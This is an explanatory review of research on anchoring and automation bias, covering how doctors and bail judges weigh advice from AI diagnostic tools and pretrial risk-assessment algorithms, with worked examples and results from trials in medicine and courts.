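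People can also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 when the problem on the blackboard began 1 × 2 × 3 and 2,250 when it began 8 × 7 × 6. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little.

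Little is at stake in a question about the United Nations, so later researchers turned to criminal sentences. Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, describes an experiment with judges and prosecutors who had an average of 13 years of experience. They read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, and then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The experimenters told them the number was random, but those who saw the higher demand still gave longer sentences. In a second version, junior lawyers produced the demand by throwing dice, which the experimenters had loaded to give the same two numbers. Although 79% of them called the number irrelevant to their decision, it influenced their sentences too. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack first reported both experiments in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006).

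In another experiment, described in *Anchoring effect* by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months. The judges knew that the "prosecutor" was a computer science student. Dividing the 8-month difference in sentences by the 22-month difference in demands gives an anchoring index of about 0.36, much the same as for the wheel of fortune. Englich reports that experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and felt more certain of their sentences.

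An anchor can also lower the number people choose. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges set damages for a serious injury. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for falling short of a $75,000 minimum, which had no bearing on what the injury was worth. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among the other judges.

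Meta-analyses support these results. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covered 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average effect (0.825, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large) that remained large after a correction for publication bias. The effect was weaker or absent when people merely happened to see a number and didn't have to compare it with anything. A 2021 meta-analysis of legal decisions by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues also found anchoring, and its strength depended on several features of the case. The summary in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* adds that the effect seems to peak at some level of demand, so absurdly high demands may not work as intended. It also notes that explicitly comparing something with the anchor did not increase the effect in the legal studies, which doesn't fit easily with the broader meta-analysis.

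Some anchoring may be a reasonable inference. When someone asks whether a car is worth more or less than £9,000, a sensible listener infers that it is probably worth about that much. Anchoring also occurs without this inference, as with the dice, because a throw gives no information about theft. With a risk score or a diagnosis, though, the inference is often correct, and the anchoring index can't distinguish it from bias.

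### Advice from algorithms

For advice, researchers usually measure each person's movement separately. The formula for the weight of advice is:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk at 30%, sees the software's estimate of 50%, and settles on 38%. Her weight of advice is (38 − 30) / (50 − 30), or 0.4. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it. It is undefined if her first estimate equals the software's, because the formula then divides by zero.

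The right weight depends on how accurate the person and the software are. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight is the person's average squared error divided by the sum of the person's and the software's average squared errors. Two equally accurate judges should get equal weight, 0.5. If the software's typical error is half as large as the doctor's, the best weight is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, so the doctor in the example would have moved only half as far as she should. People tend to move too little when the advice comes from other people. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that puts the usual weight at about 0.3.

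Two well-known papers seem to disagree about whether people treat algorithms better or worse than this. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether to stake their earnings on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They had seen the model make mistakes, and people lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistakes.

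In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked participants for numerical estimates, gave them advice and let them revise. They moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Rosbach and colleagues give an average weight of about 0.45 for algorithmic advice in that research.

Logg's participants had no record of the algorithm's mistakes, while Dietvorst's most reluctant participants had just watched it err. Logg's participants could also move their estimates part of the way towards the algorithm's, whereas Dietvorst's had to choose between the algorithm and a human forecast. Someone who gives an algorithm a weight of 0.45 ends up slightly closer to her own estimate than to the algorithm's, so she might well pick her own if she had to choose. The same attitude can therefore look like appreciation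 in one experiment and aversion in the other. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. It also weakened among people who made forecasts for a living, and their accuracy suffered as a result.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) examined what people learn from using an AI repeatedly. It asked 46 members of the public to decide whether fictional patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data and the other on data with far too many dengue cases. With the balanced version, people became better over time at following the advice when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. The unbalanced version disrupted this learning and reinforced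 a mistake people make even without AI, giving too little weight to how rare a disease is. The sample was small and the patients were invented, but the result suggests that people can learn when to trust a system if its errors are informative.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Doctors differ from most participants in these experiments because they know the subject and are responsible for the result. Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology professionals, most of them with more than 15 years of experience, on a routine task: estimating the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need to know this percentage before they can rely on a genetic test of the sample. Each participant judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

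The average weight of advice was 0.51. It was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, so time pressure made people rely on the AI somewhat more. Participants with more experience relied on it less.

These figures come from a modified formula that always gives a result between 0 and 1, so it can't show when someone moves away from the AI's estimate. Suppose a pathologist estimates 40% in the first round, the AI estimates 60%, and she answers 30% in the second round. The formula counts her as having moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's estimate, although she moved away from it. A second analysis, which accounts for direction, predicted the second-round answers by giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the person's own first estimate a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it.

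The pathologists seem to have had some ability to tell good advice from bad. The AI's weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. However, part of this gap would probably appear even if nobody had looked at the AI's advice. A person whose first guess was unusually poor tends to do better on a second attempt two weeks later, and a better answer lies closer to good advice. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap arose this way.

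On average, the AI made estimates more accurate. The typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories often need to know only whether a sample passes a threshold, and the AI made those judgments slightly worse. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25%, which one common DNA sequencing method requires. In 67 of the 560 assessments, a participant moved their estimate across the threshold to the same side as the AI's. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

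Those 38 cases are the purest form of automation bias, and they make up about 7% of all assessments. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. These rates are shares of all cases, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate must be higher among cases in which the doctor is right and the AI is wrong. The countdown made these mistakes bigger but not more common. The average error in such cases was 19 percentage points without it and 28 with it.

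### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment that tested how many planted mistakes doctors would catch. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

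| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment clearly demonstrates automation bias, but the gap between the columns probably overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because it also includes any benefit from right ones. The radiologists' unaided scores would presumably lie between the two columns. Hospital doctors who learn how their patients fared would also be unlikely to keep trusting a product that misled them in 12 cases out of 40.

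### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If doctors are swayed by the AI's answer because they see it first, one possible remedy is to make them commit to their own answer beforehand. Englich proposed something similar for the courts, where defence lawyers speak after the prosecutor and their recommendations drift towards the prosecutor's demand without their noticing. She suggested that the defence might do better to go first.

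In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy on a system that was breaking down. In a randomised trial, 48 physicians listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but in the trial it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, an extra sign that something had gone wrong. Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

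Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where every AI recommendation was wrong, so physicians caught 58% of the errors. In that block, physicians who saw the AI's answer first caught 65% of its errors, while those who judged for themselves first caught 52%, about the same as chance.

The safe conclusion from this result is that judging first didn't help, not that it made things worse. Each group had only 24 people, and scores varied widely within each group. By a rough calculation from that spread, the margin of error on the 13-point gap is about 14 points either way, although the pattern across all four blocks did differ significantly between the groups. Also, 18 of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results.

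The group that judged first gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly from block to block, and from the second block onwards it was higher than their accuracy after they had seen the AI's answer. Anchoring on the first answer can't easily explain this, because the first answer was their own.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians blamed themselves. Their confidence in their own first answers had dropped clearly by the third block, though those answers were as good as before, while their trust in the AI dropped clearly only in the fourth. Blaming themselves was reasonable given what they had heard about the system. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, the AI really is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. She will be right and the AI wrong in 3.2% of cases (0.80 × 0.04), and the reverse will happen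 in 19.2% (0.20 × 0.96). When they disagree, the AI is therefore right about six times out of seven, so she should usually defer to it.

A physician could have discovered the problem by counting how often she disagreed with the AI. She would disagree with a working AI in about two cases out of ten, but this would rise to eight out of ten in the last block, where the AI was always wrong. Few physicians seem to have noticed. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned declining reliability unprompted, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

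The trial also helps explain when people turn against an algorithm. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence quickly because they could see the model was wrong. The physicians judging heart sounds didn't learn the correct answer after each case, so a disagreement with the algorithm could mean that either one was wrong. Doctors in many clinics are in a similar position, since the true diagnosis may emerge months later or never.

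The trial's design makes it hard to say how often this would happen in practice. The AI got worse within a single session, always in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so their effect can't be separated from that of the wrong answers. The physicians also couldn't examine a patient or read a medical history, either of which might have given them reason to resist the AI's advice.

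### Good advice that doctors don't use

In the first block of the same trial, the AI was right in 90% of cases and the physicians who used it were right in 81%, so they would have done better to accept all of its recommendations. Several other studies have also found that doctors using an AI did worse than the AI alone, and this problem calls for the opposite remedy.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI's probabilities for some cases and not for others. The probabilities did not reliably improve their diagnoses. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the two as independent, even though both came from the same X-ray. An unclear shadow that misleads the radiologist may well cause the AI to err too, so agreement between them is weaker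 evidence than it seems. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

Another response is to show doctors recommendations instead of probabilities, so that they no longer have to apply their own risk thresholds. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that software should provide plain probabilities if its users apply such thresholds perfectly. When applying a threshold is hard work, building it into the software can lead to better decisions. But a built-in threshold fits only one view of how bad each mistake is, and a doctor who sees only the recommendation may not know whose view it was.

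Doctors may also leave good advice unused because they don't accept it or never ask for it. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, none of the five cardiologists consistently accepted an AI's guidance on heart scans, and those who accepted more of it generally improved more. Two became significantly more accurate, but the average gain was small and could have been due to chance. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, reports on a large trial in British general practice in which giving clinics an AI stethoscope did not significantly raise the number of heart failure diagnoses overall, mainly because many doctors didn't use it consistently. Bail judges also often reject an algorithm's advice, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in their review, *Man and Machine*.

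Such devices can detect a lot of disease when doctors use them. HealthDay's *AI-enabled stethoscope detects more valvular heart disease cases* describes a study of 357 patients aged 50 or over. Examination with an AI stethoscope detected 92% of significant heart valve disease, compared with 46% for an ordinary stethoscope. It also raised the rate of false alarms among patients without the disease from 4% to 13%. The study doesn't show how much the doctors deferred to the device, but if they had ignored it, they would have missed many patients who needed treatment.

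The strongest evidence that AI advice can help comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In half of the trial, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the usual practice. In the other half, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, though this difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support.

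The results of the Swedish trial and the 2023 mammography experiment are compatible. Dratsch and colleagues chose wrong suggestions to see whether radiologists would reject them, while the Swedish trial tested a real system on ordinary patients, for most of whom its advice was presumably sound. Radiologists in the trial may well have followed some wrong advice, but they still found more cancers overall. Because the trial tested the whole workflow, it can't show how much of the gain came from radiologists changing their minds and how much from the software directing their attention to the right images.

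### When influence does harm

All of these results fit a simple count of correct decisions gained and lost. When a doctor and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so switching to the AI's answer gains a correct decision if the AI was right and loses one if it was wrong.

| Cases in which the AI is right | How often the doctor switches | Gained | Lost | Net change |
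|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Half the time, whoever is right | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| 30 | Half the time, whoever is right | 15 | 35 | −20 |
| 30 | 80% when the AI is right, 10% when it is wrong | 24 | 7 | +17 |

AI advice makes a doctor's decisions worse only when the AI is often wrong in the cases where they disagree and she can't tell when it is wrong. She gains if the AI is usually right in those cases, even if she can't tell good advice from bad, and if she can tell, she gains even from an AI that is usually wrong. Both conditions for doing worse held for the physicians in the last block of the heart-sound trial and, to a lesser extent, for the pathologists whose samples lay on the other side of the threshold from the AI's estimate.

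For a single decision, being influenced by advice is harmful only when the advice is wrong and the person can't tell. The Swedish radiologists had help worth taking, and the radiologists in Agarwal's study lost accuracy by sticking to their own views.

Safeguards need to help doctors tell good advice from bad. Otherwise, asking doctors to judge first or be more sceptical reduces the influence of both. Doctors can tell them apart better when they have information the AI lacks, such as a patient's history, or when they promptly learn which past decisions were right. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share the job of watching for malfunctions, because they can track a system's output across thousands of patients. If a hospital recorded its doctors' answers before they saw the AI's, it could notice a sudden rise in disagreements even if each doctor blamed their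 own on having a bad day.

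## Bail judges and risk scores

A doctor may eventually find out whether a diagnosis was right, but an American bail judge can check her prediction only for the defendants she releases, because someone in jail can't miss a court date. This makes it hard for judges to learn from their mistakes and for researchers to tell whether a risk score helps judges.

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides how the defendant will wait for trial. She can release him on a promise to return, perhaps with conditions such as regular meetings with a court officer. She can also set money bail, which keeps him in jail unless he can deposit a certain sum. The decision often takes a few minutes. The law requires her to consider the risk that he will fail to appear in court and, in many places, that he will commit a new crime.

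Many courts give the judge a score for these risks. The American Constitution Society (2018) counted dozens of jurisdictions and at least six entire states that used such tools before trial, and at least 28 states that used them in sentencing. One of the best known is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. It adds up points for nine factors, most of them from the defendant's criminal record. Age affects the result, but race and gender don't. The judge sees a score from 1 to 6 for failing to appear, another from 1 to 6 for new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A separate formula, which reflects how much risk the local authorities will tolerate, combines these predictions into a recommendation.

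### How often judges follow the recommendation

Judges often reject these recommendations. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) covers 251,917 decisions in New York City from 2021 to 2023. The city's assessment predicts only whether a defendant will return to court, which is also the focus of state law. It recommended unconditional release in 88% of cases. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* breaks down the results by charge. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) describes an updated version of the assessment, which scores eight factors.

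| Charge | Assessment recommended release | Judges followed that recommendation | Judges released, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Non-violent felony | 77% | 51% | 42% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 25% |

The assessment recommended release about as often for violent felonies as for non-violent ones, but judges treated the two very differently. They were probably reacting to the seriousness of the charge or to a danger that the assessment leaves out. Many of these overrides may therefore reflect a disagreement about what bail is for rather than about who will return to court. An override didn't always mean jail, since judges set bail in 41% of the violent felony cases where the assessment recommended release and the law allowed bail.

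Other overrides are harder to defend. Judges gave extra weight to unstable housing and earlier warrants, which the assessment already included. In violent felony cases, they released 26% of Black defendants and 43% of white defendants. Across all charges, the assessment had recommended release for the two groups at similar rates (87% and 85%).

The table also implies that judges released only about 6% of the violent-felony defendants whom the assessment didn't recommend for release, compared with 30% of those it did. Judges see the same warrants and missed court dates and would probably have favoured many of the same people without the assessment, so the gap shouldn't be attributed to it alone.

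*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), found large differences between judges who use the same kind of tool. Fifteen percent of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judge's age, area and previous occupation predicted some of the variation, but half of it remained unexplained. Judges who followed the recommendations most often released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least often, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate.

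That last result suggests that the stricter judges could release more people without a rise in crime, but it doesn't show that the tool made the other judges lenient. When the recommendation is to release, a lenient judge who never read the assessment would still be counted as following it. The same doubt applies to Mecklenburg County, where judges set conditions consistent with the PSA's recommendations 61% of the time. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release*, a summary from a funder of research on the PSA, acknowledges that the tool's effect is difficult to separate from the effects of other changes made alongside it.

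### Which overrides improve on the algorithm

The right to override is most valuable when judges have information that the algorithm doesn't use. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges use that right well. They studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Each judge received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation, and details left out of the algorithm, such as a description of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

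The recommendations still influenced the judges. The algorithm recommends detention for anyone with the top score of 6 for new crime, and the share of defendants released falls by nearly 14 percentage points at that cut-off. Defendants just above and below the cut-off are much alike, so the drop must come largely from what the judge reads in the report. But the displayed score also changes from 5 to 6 there, so the drop combines the effects of the score and the recommendation.

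Angelova and colleagues had to separate skill from leniency to assess the overrides. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 miss court or get arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20%. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to 14 such cases, or 17.5%, then her choices raised the rate by 2.5 points. Leniency can't explain the difference, because the number of people released is the same in both cases.

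The judge jailed some people whom the algorithm would have released, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. To address this, Angelova and colleagues relied on a rota that assigns judges to cases almost at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and their cases show how almost all of that group behaves when released. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released the whole group.

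By this measure, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10%, about six of the 62 judges, beat the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court can't tell from its override rate whether its judges improve on the algorithm. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses,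 which are weak predictors of risk.

These findings assume that judges aim only to prevent misconduct, as the law there requires. A judge who cared mainly about new crimes might look unskilled on a measure that also counts missed court dates. But the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

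Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw the recommendation in only some cases. A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for every one. The judge received a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only when the case number was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added information about the defendant's job and family.

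The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return that requires no deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial, with the same judge deciding both groups. Staff calculated a recommendation even when the judge didn't see it, so researchers can count how often the judge's decision matched it by chance or by shared judgement. The table is calculated from counts in the paper's 2024 version.

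| Recommendation | Judge's decision matched, without printout | Judge's decision matched, with printout | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) | 3.4 |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | 8.3 |
| All cases | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) | 5.6 |

The judge's decisions matched about three in four recommendations when the judge had the printout, and 69.9% without it. The printout therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Without the printout, the judge would have disagreed with 30.1% of the recommendations, and seeing them removed a little under a fifth of that disagreement.

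Judges' decisions matched the recommendations in 70% of the cases where they had no printout. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of AI and judicial decisions mistakenly reports this as the rate at which judges in the group with printouts followed the recommendations.

With the printout, the judge set cash bail more often where the PSA recommended it and less often where it recommended a signature bond, as the table shows. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall share of defendants who received cash bail was almost the same, at 25.2% without the printout and 25.6% with it.

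To find out whether the decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who goes on to commit a new crime, and setting cash bail for someone who wouldn't have committed one. The second kind can't be identified in any single case, but random assignment lets researchers measure a change in how often it happens. Suppose 75 of every 100 defendants in each group would commit no new crime on a signature bond. If the judge gives one to 55 of those 75 without the printout and to 57 with it, unnecessary cash bail falls from 20 people to 18. The researchers don't know that the number is 75, but it is the same in both groups, so they can still calculate the fall of 2.

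The printouts made no significant difference to either kind of mistake or to the total. The judge moved somewhat towards the recommendations, apparently about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

Following the PSA every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. The data favour the judge over the PSA alone if one unnecessary cash bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond that ends in a new crime. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, now an old language model, and its decisions were also harsher than the judge's.

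This result and that of Angelova and colleagues, whose algorithm beat 90% of judges, can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same number of people, whereas the Dane County comparison used the county's own threshold. The PSA there recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still produce worse decisions if officials set its threshold too high or too low.

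The trial tested only one judge, and the published analysis uses interim data covering around 40% of the enrolled cases. A2J Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report* gave summer 2022 as the expected date for a final report. The judge also saw printouts in half of the cases, and may have learned from them how the PSA treats different kinds of record. If that knowledge affected the judge's decisions in the cases without a printout, the true influence is larger than 5.6 points.

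### Kentucky adds a recommendation to an existing prediction

Each printout in the Dane County trial contained both a prediction and a recommendation, so the trial's results don't show which one influenced the judge. Kentucky introduced the two at different times, which allowed Albright to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone.

Kentucky's tool was a checklist that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. A court officer phoned the judge, described the case and could mention the risk level, but not the points. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the scores were calculated. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

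The law recommended no money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for low- and moderate-risk cases. These were about 90% of all cases, but judges had been setting lenient bail in only 32%. To match existing practice, legislators would have had to limit the recommendation to scores below 4. The predictions did not require either cutoff, and legislators chose 14 because they wanted fewer people in jail.

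Albright first used differences-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time in two groups. If something other than the reform had made Kentucky's judges more lenient in 2011, lenient bail should have become more common for high-risk defendants too. It rose by 15 percentage points, from a starting level of 31%, for defendants at low or moderate risk, but didn't rise noticeably for those at high risk. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the reform. They did so before the reform, but the data cover less than three months of that period.

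The reform also had many other provisions. One required police to issue citations for many minor offences instead of making arrests, which would have changed the mix of people who came before a judge. Albright therefore excluded the offences it affected, which left about 131,000 cases.

Her second comparison includes only defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points and one with 14 are nearly the same, but after the reform only the first came with a recommendation of lenient bail. The difference in how judges treated them isn't all due to the recommendation, because the judge also heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and those with 14 points were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the reform, so subtracting the gap in treatment before the reform from the gap after it removes their effect.

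| Gap in lenient bail, percentage points | Before the reform | After the reform | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The 6.2-point estimate of the recommendation's effect is still slightly too high. Before the reform, officers and judges could leave the risk level out of the telephone call, but the new law required them to discuss it. Some of the change may therefore come from judges hearing risk levels for the first time.

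The cut-off between low and moderate risk can be used to correct for this. Defendants on both sides of it received the same recommendation, so any gap between them reflects the risk level alone. That gap was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points afterwards, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. The other 20% could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, so the effect of the recommendation was between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off received lenient bail, so the recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more likely for these marginal cases.

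The 80% is a rough figure, because the 2-point change behind it wasn't statistically significant. Albright therefore added a check that doesn't depend on it, looking at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge would know they were low-risk without the label, so the recommendation gave judges almost no new information about them. It still changed their outcomes, with the share receiving lenient bail rising about 15 points from 66% after the reform.

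### Whether the recommendation lowers the blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone without money bail and that person commits a crime, the mistake is very public, while nobody can see the mistake of keeping a harmless person in jail. Once the legislature has recommended release, the judge can say that she followed its advice.

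A version of her model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a judge faces an average penalty of 1 for setting money bail, because she may be criticized for keeping people in jail, and a penalty of 10 for releasing someone who then commits a crime. She should choose lenient bail when the chance of a crime is below 1/10, or 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame, the second penalty drops to 5 and the threshold rises to 1/5, or 20%. She now releases a defendant whose risk she puts at 15% without requiring money bail, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

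In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, fear of blame made an official harsher because the software had recommended refusal, while in Kentucky it made judges more lenient. This fear pushes people toward whichever choice the designer recommends, so the person who sets the threshold has a good deal of power over the outcome, even when judges can override the recommendation in two words.

Some anecdotes support this account. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man out on low bail killed people, and critics pointed out that the bail hadn't been consistent with the man's risk assessment. Angelova and colleagues found that the less skilled judges detained more low-risk people after another defendant was arrested for a serious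 violent crime while on release. The researchers interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event, but fear of similar news coverage would produce the same pattern.

Judges in Kentucky already had the predictions in most cases, so the recommendations can't have mattered only because they conveyed a prediction. But the data don't establish that blame is the reason. Judges may have read the law as a statement of how much risk the state was willing to accept, and thought it proper to comply, much as savers treat a default as advice. Some may simply have preferred not to give a reason. Either explanation would also produce a rise for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk defendants. A stronger test of the blame explanation would be whether the recommendation had more effect on judges about to face an election.

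### Effects that fade and recommendations that are wrong

Some defendants who are spared money bail would have paid it and gone home anyway, so a large change in bail decisions can produce a small change in who is in jail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied the whole 2011 reform and found that judges set bail quite differently after the law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. Both changes then shrank as judges returned to their earlier habits.

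Albright's and Stevenson's findings are compatible. Albright isolated the recommendation's effect on the first bail decision and covered only the period up to June 2013, two years after the reform. Stevenson measured the whole reform's effect, including later outcomes for defendants. A recommendation can clearly influence judges' decisions in its first years without permanently changing how many people wait for trial in jail.

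Virginia had a similar experience with a sentencing tool it introduced in 2003, which recommends keeping some low-risk offenders out of prison. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in 2024 that the tool's effect on sentences decreased over time. Judges departed from its advice in predictable ways. An offender's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black offenders received longer ones. Following the tool systematically would have meant shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending.

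It isn't clear why the effects faded. Judges may have found the advice poor, or they may have noticed that nothing happened to them when they ignored it. The second explanation would fit the blame account, because a recommendation protects a judge from blame only if someone cares whether the judge followed it.

The studies so far do not show how judges respond when a recommendation is a mistake. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found such mistakes in the use of sentencing guidelines, which are older and simpler than the algorithms but also turn facts about the offence and the offender into a recommendation. The people who calculate the recommended sentence sometimes make arithmetic errors, so a judge can receive different recommendations for two similar offenders. Albright reports that the researchers found these errors changed the sentences, both when the recommendation was too high and when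 it was too low.

The judges' response to miscalculated scores is a real-world counterpart to the experiments in which dice influenced legal professionals' sentences. It is also better evidence of over-reliance than a low override rate, because the judges had the correct facts and the error gave them no new information. But a judge who trusts the arithmetic has some reason to be influenced by the score, and her mistake is failing to check it.

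### Whether judges rely too much on these tools

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. They cite the frequent overrides, the Dane County result and the fading effect in Virginia. The two conclusions need separate tests, because influence isn't always harmful.

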